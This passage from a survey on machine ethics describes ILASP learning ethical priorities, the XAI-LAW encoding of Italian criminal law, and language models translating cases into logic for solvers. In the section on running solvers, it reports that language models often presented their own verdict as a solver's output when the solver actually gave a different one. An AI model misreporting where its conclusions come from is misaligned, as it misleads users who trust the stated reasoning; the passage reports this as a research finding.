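The threshold turns the degrees back into a yes or no, since the robot has to open the curtains or leave them closed. The method lets the person whose privacy is at stake set that threshold. She has less control over "highly distressed", which the robot infers from her age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. A fever could raise several of these readings at once, and the robot might then open the curtains on someone who was undressed and ill but not distressed. Assadi and Inverardi point out that nobody has yet fully implemented and validated a fuzzy system for making ethical decisions.

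## Learning exceptions and priorities from decided cases: ILASP and XAI-LAW

The rules that XHAIL learned for the care robot Hal classify an act as unethical or not. They don't rank unethical acts, so they can't help the robot choose the lesser wrong when every option has something wrong with it. In ASP, weak constraints express such priorities, and ILASP can learn them from examples. ILASP can also learn hard constraints and choice rules, which list the available options.

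### Examples that describe whole outcomes

Most ILP systems learn from single atoms labelled true or false. An ILASP example describes part of an answer set, called a partial interpretation. It lists atoms that the answer set must contain (the inclusions) and atoms that it must not contain (the exclusions). It can also have a context, a small program that applies only to that example. This one is about a bedroom with an emergency:

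```
#pos(case3, {}, {forbidden(b3)}, {bedroom(b3). emergency(b3).}).
```

There are no inclusions, `forbidden(b3)` is an exclusion, and the last pair of braces holds the context. A positive example requires at least one answer set to fit the description, while a negative example, written `#neg`, requires that none do. XHAIL checks only that its examples hold in some answer set, so an example cannot rule out an outcome in every answer set.

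Law and colleagues illustrate the difference with three coins. From two observed tosses of all three, ILASP learns that every coin lands on either heads or tails. Given a negative example in which the first coin lands on tails, it adds the fact that this coin always lands on heads. An ethicist could likewise use negative examples to teach a planner that no acceptable plan contains a certain act.

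Neither kind of example can teach a weak constraint, which affects only how answer sets are ranked. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) therefore introduced ordering examples, which state that one outcome is preferable to another. A brave ordering must hold for at least one pair of answer sets that fit the two outcomes described, and a cautious ordering for every such pair. The two kinds of ordering are equivalent if each context has only one answer set.

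### Ranking safety above privacy

Suppose a home robot can look into private rooms to check for hazards, and its owner compares some possible days.

```
#pos(calm,    {}, {}, {}).
#pos(peek,    {}, {}, {intrusion(1).}).
#pos(patrol,  {}, {}, {intrusion(1). intrusion(2). intrusion(3).}).
#pos(neglect, {}, {}, {hazard(stove).}).
#brave_ordering(patrol, neglect, <).
#brave_ordering(calm, peek, <).
```

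The sign `<` means the first outcome is strictly preferred. The owner would rather accept three intrusions than have the robot miss a burning stove, and would rather have no intrusion than one. The mode declarations allow weak constraints with one condition (`hazard(X)` or `intrusion(X)`), a weight of 1 or −1, and a priority level of 1 or 2. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate constraints, which ILASP can combine.

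| Learned program | Prefers patrol to neglect | Prefers calm to peek |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizes hazards only | yes | no, a tie |
| Penalizes intrusions only | no | yes |
| Rewards intrusions only | yes | no |
| Penalizes both on the same level | no, 3 against 1 | yes |
| Penalizes both, intrusions on the higher level | no | yes |
| Penalizes both, hazards on the higher level | yes | yes |

ILASP therefore returns the last program:

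```
:~ hazard(X).    [1@2, X]
:~ intrusion(X). [1@1, X]
```

Under these constraints, no number of intrusions can outweigh one hazard, although the owner said only that three do not. The absolute priority comes from the mode declarations, which give ILASP no other way to rank a hazard as worse than three intrusions. If they also allowed a weight of 5, ILASP could put both constraints on one level and give hazards that weight. The resulting program would fit the two comparisons equally well and be just as short.

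A third comparison overturns the ranking. Suppose the owner would rather risk one hazard than suffer ten intrusions. None of the combinations of the eight candidates fits all three comparisons, so ILASP finds no solution. Once the programmer allows a weight of 5, it learns a trade-off instead, because 3 < 5 < 10:

```
:~ hazard(X).    [5@1, X]
:~ intrusion(X). [1@1, X]
```

No set of weak constraints could satisfy an owner whose preferences formed a cycle, like the one that GenEth's principles can produce.

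Law and colleagues tested how many comparisons ILASP needs, using timetables for student interviews. The 184 candidate constraints could form over a million programs of up to three constraints each. After about ten random comparisons, the learned program agreed with the hidden target program on the ranking of about 90% of timetable pairs. The comparisons were all consistent because the target program generated them.

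### Mistaken comparisons

People don't always judge cases consistently, so ILASP allows each example to carry a penalty. It then looks for the program with the lowest sum of its length and the penalties of the examples it fails to cover. In *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018), accuracy on two artificial tasks stayed well above 90% even when 20% of the labels were wrong.

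Penalties can also make ILASP return a bad rule where it would otherwise have reported a failure. Suppose each of the owner's three comparisons has a penalty of 10 and the candidates are the original eight. The program that puts safety first has a length of 2 and fails only the third comparison, so it scores 12. The program that penalizes intrusions only has a length of 1 and fails only the first comparison, so it scores 11. ILASP returns the second, lower-scoring program, and the robot ignores hazards completely. If another member of the household repeated the first comparison, the scores would be 12 and 21, and safety would come first again.

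### Italian criminal law as a program

Courts have left a large supply of decided cases. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, wrote 17 articles of the Italian Criminal Code as ASP rules and used ILASP to learn further rules from past judgments. The articles cover crimes against the person, such as beatings and personal injury, and property crimes. This is the rule for snatch theft, where R is the offender (*reo* in Italian), V the victim and C the stolen object:

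```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

Violence against the object makes the theft a snatch theft, unless there was also violence against the person, which makes it a robbery. The distinction can depend on how closely the object was attached to the victim's body, but the law doesn't define degrees of attachment. The program therefore uses a choice rule to produce one answer set for each level of attachment, and new evidence can eliminate some of these answer sets. In one example, a photograph shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist. Dovier and colleagues print a constraint for this case that excludes levels below 2. This seems backwards, because higher levels mean closer attachment (earrings locked to the earlobes have level 4). The constraint would exclude the loose levels and point towards robbery, the more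 serious crime.

The tool explains a verdict with a tree of reasons in ordinary language. For example, it explains that Carlo is guilty of injuring Beatrice because he caused her a skin lesion, a skin lesion is an illness, and he intended to harm her. Over 30 test cases, these explanations took 0.078 seconds on average to generate, and graphs of the same reasoning took 1.65 seconds.

To learn from judgments, Dovier and colleagues took cases from two legal databases and encoded them by hand, with the facts as the context. One judgment led to this rule:

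```
damage(R,V) :- slap(R,V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.
```

Precedents don't become part of the law in Italy, so when the program uses a rule learned from decided cases, it adds the atom `using_judgment` to the answer set. A judge can then see that the result does not rest on the articles of law alone.

### Learning time and the number of possible rules

Dovier and colleagues specified the candidate rules in two ways. They either listed them by hand or had ILASP generate them from mode declarations.

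| Subject | Judgments | Source of the candidates | Candidate rules | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and robbery | about 22 | by hand | 11 | 0.2 s |
| Beatings and personal injury | about 22 | by hand | 21 | 0.2 s |
| Crimes against the person | 70 | by hand | 531 | 3.0 s |
| Aggravating circumstances | about 22 | mode declarations | 5,418 | 6.1 s |
| Beatings and personal injury | about 22 | mode declarations | 93,996 | 549.6 s |

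For beatings and personal injury, switching to mode declarations increased the learning time from a quarter of a second to nine minutes. For theft and robbery and for crimes against the person, mode declarations would have needed more memory than the computer had, because criminal law uses so many specific predicates.

With a hand-written list, ILASP only selects among rules that a person has already thought of. The slap rule itself is Dovier and colleagues' example of a hand-written candidate. Selecting from a list is still useful for checking which of a lawyer's proposed rules fit the judgments, but it discovers much less than the word "learning" suggests. Dovier and colleagues report no accuracy on judgments not used in training, so it is unclear how well the rules would predict a new verdict.

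ILASP is slow on large rule spaces because every version starts by generating all the candidates. FastLAS, a related system, uses each example to narrow the candidates to those that could matter. But it can't learn weak constraints and doesn't support ordering examples, as *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) explains. A researcher who wants to learn moral priorities as weak constraints therefore has to use ILASP and keep the list of candidates short.

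### When precedents conflict

In 2008 Italy's highest court of appeal classified neck pain as an illness, so someone who causes it can be guilty of personal injury. In 2022 a court in Bari held that it is only pain. Lawyers have three maxims for such conflicts: the more specific ruling prevails over the more general, the higher authority over the lower, and the later ruling over the earlier. Here the 2008 ruling would prevail by authority, but the 2022 ruling would prevail by date.

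When the maxims disagree, Dovier and colleagues don't choose between them. They add a rule that reports the conflict:

```
contradiction("not illness", "illness", I) :- only_pain(I), illness(I).
```

They use the same predicate when a judgment contradicts the code, as when a court convicted someone of snatch theft although the facts met the definition of robbery. This is more transparent than a vote because it shows the judge a question that the law has not settled. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025), by contrast, keeps a rule only if it applies to more than half of a group of five to ten precedents, to exclude isolated exceptions. This would also exclude a new, justified exception, because it begins with a single case.

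XAI-LAW learns only from positive and negative examples. If higher courts resolved enough of these conflicts between maxims, ILASP could perhaps learn from ordering examples which maxim usually prevails.

### What judges did and what is right

ILASP searches for rules that reproduce the verdicts it receives, so if the courts were unjust, rules that fit well reproduce the injustice. Penalties for noise let ILASP disregard scattered mistakes, but they don't solve this problem, because a prejudice that most judges share is a regular pattern and a rule that captures it avoids many penalties.

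The usual reply is that people can read the rules and remove the bad ones. Dovier and colleagues contrast their tool with COMPAS, a proprietary American program for predicting reoffending, whose critics object to its secrecy and possible racial bias. Readability would certainly help if ILASP learned a rule like this one:

```
intent_to_harm(R,V) :- slap(R,V), foreign(R).
```

Any reviewer would notice the last condition. A condition such as `no_fixed_address(R)` is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to know which groups it mostly affects. A bias in the facts would not appear in the rules. In Carlo's case, the intent to harm is a fact that somebody entered. If judges were quicker to find intent in foreign defendants, the person encoding the judgments would copy those findings into the contexts, and ILASP could learn a neutral rule that anyone who intends and causes harm is guilty. To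 detect the bias, a reviewer would have to compare the findings for different groups of defendants.

A larger set of rules is also harder to read. D'Asaro used FastLAS to learn rules for who may access a company's files, using a log of about 450 requests. When the rules had to fit every request, FastLAS learned around 55, including one that admits a single named user. With a penalty of 1 for each unexplained request, it learned only about nine, which also did better on new requests, with an F1 score of 0.974 instead of 0.929. A reviewer can check nine rules properly, but the shorter list may leave out a justified exception.

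Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, suggest using ILASP to look for prejudice in neural networks. They trained networks on people's preferences among recipes and had ILASP approximate each network with up to five weak constraints. The constraints agreed with the networks on about 70% of comparisons, so a reviewer could find nothing wrong with them and still miss a bias in the other 30%. XAI-LAW doesn't have this gap because its rules produce the verdicts.

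### From recipes to moral values

The human preferences in these tests of ILASP are about things like food and cars. The experiment closest to ethics learned from a machine. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, started with a simulated car that had learned through reinforcement learning to put the safety of pedestrians first, ahead of its passengers' safety and reaching its goal. They recorded its behaviour, turned it into 4,000 examples and had ILASP search about 300 candidate rules. In five seconds it learned three rules that cover about 70% of the examples. This is the first:

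```
move_fast(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 1, ped_pos(D,P), P > 2.
```

The car drives fast in direction D if the goal is more than one square away and a pedestrian in that direction is more than two squares away. The other two rules determine when it drives slowly. Veronese and colleagues then used the rules to drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios, with slow driving as the default when no rule applied.

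| Average per scenario | Original car | Car with the learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |

The difference for pedestrians is too small to mean much, but the car now hits an obstacle in about a third of scenarios, mostly while driving by default. None of the three rules mentions obstacles, so the car no longer prioritizes its passengers' safety. A reviewer could have noticed this omission by reading the rules before the first test drive.

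## Language models that translate situations into logic

Dovier and colleagues encoded the facts of each Italian judgment by hand, as is done for most programs in machine ethics. The chatbot monitor of 2021 had an automatic translator, but it could handle only a few kinds of sentence. Large language models, such as Claude and GPT, can try to translate almost any text. Researchers are therefore trying systems in which a language model translates a situation, and sometimes the rules too, into logic, and a solver draws the conclusion.

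### A stolen loaf, step by step

A man with no money and no legal way to get food breaks a bakery window and steals a loaf for his sister's starving child. Suppose the law excuses a theft that is necessary to feed somebody who is starving. A language model might translate the story and the law like this:

```
steals_for(man,child).  starving(child).
necessity(P) :- steals_for(P,C), starving(C), not legal_means(P).
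offence(P)   :- steals_for(P,C), not necessity(P).
```

The solver derives `necessity(man)` and therefore doesn't derive `offence(man)`. The language model then reports that the man committed no offence. Mistakes can occur at any step.

| Step | Possible mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the predicates | none for the amount stolen | a man who empties the shop is excused too |
| Write the facts | leave out that the man has savings | he is wrongly excused |
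| Write the facts | write `hungry(child)` | he is wrongly convicted |
| Write the rules | forget `not legal_means(P)` | a rich man is excused |
| Run the solver | a missing bracket | an error message and no verdict |
| Report the result | ignore the solver's output | any verdict is possible |

Only the missing bracket stops the program from running. With `hungry(child)`, clingo would print a message that nothing defines `starving`, but it would print the same message about `legal_means` for the correct program, where `legal_means` is left undefined on purpose.

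### Dilemmas from novels

In October 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind used this division of labour to collect moral dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had the language model Gemma-4 31B extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, almost half of them from *Les Misérables*. For each dilemma, the model wrote a premise P and two duties, D1 and D2, as formulas for Z3, a solver that checks whether formulas can all be true together. A dilemma passed if

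- P and D1 can be true together,
- P and D2 can be true together, and
- P, D1 and D2 cannot all be true together.

Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. The instructions to the model include the stolen loaf as a worked example. With shorter names, it looks like this (`=>` means "implies"):

```
; premise
(assert starving)
(assert (not legal_means))
(assert stolen)
; first duty: compassion
(assert (=> starving stolen))
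; second duty: obeying the law
(assert (not stolen))
```

This example fails the second test because the premise states that the man stole the bread, so he can't fulfil the duty not to steal it. The encoding treats his choice as a fact, and deleting the third `assert` fixes this. Z3 found the same kind of mistake in a batch of 130 invented dilemmas. Of the 130, 101 passed, 20 had duties that could be fulfilled together, and nine were unusable, mostly because the premise ruled out one of the duties.

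Z3 can't catch the other fault in the example. Neither duty mentions `legal_means`, so if the man had a full purse, the first duty would still require him to steal, and the repaired encoding would still pass as a dilemma. A better translation would make feeding the child the duty and state how the child can be fed:

```
(assert (=> fed (or legal_means stolen)))
(assert (=> starving fed))
```

The conflict now disappears if the man has legal means. The instructions make such faults more likely because they suggest writing conflicting duties as X and not X. Any such pair passes all three tests if the premise is consistent and doesn't settle whether X is true, regardless of what happens in the novel. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding, not the story.

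Z3 uses classical logic, without the default negation of ASP. If the translator omitted the fact that the man has no legal means, Z3 could set `legal_means` to true, and the improved encoding would no longer contain a dilemma. An ASP version would treat `legal_means` as false because nothing supports it, so the dilemma would remain. The study also encodes every duty as a hard constraint, which can't express that the duty to feed a child outweighs the duty not to steal a loaf. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest weighted constraints, which ASP already has.

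### Consistent but not valid

A smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, was trained on the 156 dilemmas. It argued each one from the standpoint of five ethical theories, which gave 780 prompts. For each prompt, the model generated eight answers and compared every pair in both orders. The training rewarded the answers it rated as better argued.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
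| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

"Consistency" in the title refers to the first row, not to logical consistency. The model's verdicts became much more stable when the options were reordered, but its judgment was no better on the other three tests. Someone who ran only the reordering test would think the model's judgment had improved.

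The result provides little evidence about solvers, because Z3 only selected the training dilemmas and had no part in the verdicts. Every trained version of the model learned from dilemmas that had passed Z3, so no comparison isolates the effect of that check.

### How often the programs are right

Language models have become good at writing ASP for precisely stated problems. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems in a single attempt. Szeider instead let Claude Sonnet 4.5 run clingo, read the error messages and test its program before submitting it. The model solved all 128 problems in every run, and the hard ones took an average of 7.7 rounds of running code.

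These are general problems such as logic puzzles and timetables, not ethical rules. Szeider also created them with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the set may contain few problems that this model has difficulty expressing. The model can check its own work on a puzzle because the description includes every condition that a solution must satisfy, but it cannot do this for a rule with an open-textured term such as "professional".

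Many mistakes are easy to see even without such feedback. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) ranks five kinds of error in model-written ASP for general reasoning tasks by how often they occurred. In the most common kind, clingo returned nothing, for example because stray text followed the program. The fourth most common was a single answer that was plausible but wrong. This kind is the most dangerous in ethics because nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

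*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes chatbots built on s(CASP) that use a language model to turn a user's words into predicates and the conclusions back into words.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on legal rules, comparing their direct answers with answers from Prolog programs they wrote. The table gives the best score of any model on the hardest cases. The first two rows show percentages of correct answers, and the others show F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the two possible answers.

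| Task | Through Prolog | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate federal tax | 44.4 | 41.2 |
| Calculate airline baggage fees | 90.8 | 37.8 |
| Decide whether a claim about tax follows | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Decide an immigration appeal | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Answer a question on housing law | 46.8 | 32.1 |

Prolog helped greatly on the baggage-fee task, where the rules are exact and the models had example programs to imitate. The other differences are less certain because each task had only 28 to 80 hard cases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

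Dou and colleagues then examined the cases that three of the models got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, about half came from wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. Prolog executed these programs correctly but still returned the wrong answer, which is strong evidence that a solver guarantees only that the verdict follows from the program.

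### When nobody runs the solver

Even that guarantee holds only if the verdict comes from the solver. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five language models whether statements follow from clauses in real confidentiality agreements, contradict them, or do neither. The models did this in three ways: answering directly, writing formulas and stating what a solver would conclude, and writing formulas that the solver Z3 then evaluated.

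| Model | Direct | Model evaluates its formulas | Z3 evaluates them | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Unusable code, which counts as an error, is what remained after three rounds of repair. (For Claude, the printed breakdown of Z3's errors adds up to only 12%, which would put its accuracy at 88% and make Z3 the best method.)

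When the models evaluated their own formulas, they often presented a verdict as the solver's when Z3 actually gave a different one. The share ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. A user who saw formulas followed by a conclusion would assume that the conclusion came from the formulas. Software can prevent this by running the solver itself and showing its output unchanged.

The models' formulas sometimes added obligations that weren't in the contract, and often left out an assumption needed for a statement to follow from it. But it isn't always clear which assumptions a translator may add. For example, one clause allows the use of information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might infer that nobody may use it for purposes outside the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement defines the purpose of disclosure. Two trained annotators agreed on 81%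 of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement had enough support.

### Applying rules without a solver

The alternative is to give a language model the rule and the case and ask for a verdict. Rules with exceptions to exceptions are a known weakness of this method. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 on an invented law for certifying spacecraft. The model got 61 of 68 cases right, then failed all 70 repeat attempts at the seven it had missed. A revised prompt reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

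In April, the model offered under the same name gave only about one wrong answer in 68, with no announced change. The weakness may therefore be disappearing. But a company that had tested the model in March would not have known that it had changed, whereas a solver gives the same verdict until somebody changes the program.

Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a solver-based system. The system's perfect score on their 225 cases means little, because the cases test whether its answers match the rules the team encoded. The better evidence is that the system was significantly more accurate than each of three language models on 949 legal cases from other researchers.

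Applying a rule directly has an advantage when the rule's wording fits its purpose badly. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb customers. A blind man's guide dog violates only the text of the rule, while a badly behaved monkey violates only its purpose. In an experiment with 115 people and four language models, both text and purpose influenced the verdicts of the people and of every model.

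The models could have memorized published cases, so Nunes and colleagues also wrote new ones after the models' training data ended. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did all four models, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. The influence of text and purpose was robust across all five of their experiments, which covered 13 models.

A literal translation of the ban is much cruder:

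```
violation(P) :- brings(P,A), dog(A).
```

The solver concludes that the blind man broke the rule and the owner of the monkey did not. A programmer can add exceptions, but only for animals that somebody has thought of. A language model could instead classify an animal as disruptive or not and pass the result to the solver as a fact. This would allow flexibility in applying vague rules while still using the solver to work out reliably how rules interact, but the verdict would depend on a classification that the solver can't check.

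### Checking the translation

Syntax is the easiest part of the translation to get right. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports that up to 99% of formulas were syntactically correct, even with some small models. Checking their meaning is harder, and repeating the same request may produce a different program. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) found that outputs varied even when the settings were fixed to prevent variation.

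A second language model can review the translation. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), GPT-5.2 reviewed mathematical statements that newer models had translated for the proof checker Lean. Confirmed errors appeared in 0.5% of the usable translations by GPT-6 Astra and 1.4% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. The true rates are probably higher, since the reviewer misses about one error in six, but current models still seem to translate mathematics very well. However, mathematical terms have agreed definitions, unlike terms such as "necessity".

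*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) proposes another check, comparing the verdicts of several translations of the same law. If one version of the theft law contains `not legal_means(P)` and another doesn't, they give different verdicts on a thief with savings. A lawyer can settle that case without reading any code. The method misses mistakes that all the versions share, which are a real risk if the same language model wrote them all. The paper also cites a study of European data protection law in which most failures came from choices about what to represent, not from faulty logic.

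To make such choices visible, *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) puts a reviewable layer between the text and the ASP program. This layer records separately whether there is evidence for a fact and evidence against it. If the baker testifies that the thief had savings and his sister denies it, the record shows a conflict, whereas in plain ASP, `legal_means(man)` and `-legal_means(man)` together would leave no answer set. People can also correct the rules, as in *Principles2Plan* (2025), where a language model proposes specific ethical rules from broad principles and a user refines them.

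Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to direct the human review. When a case is undecided, the solver would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would decide it, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the theft case, the lawyer might have to judge whether the man had any legal way to get food. This is much less work than checking the whole translation. But the solver can only suggest assumptions that the program can express, so if the translator left out the amount stolen, nobody would be asked whether the man took one loaf or everything in the shop.
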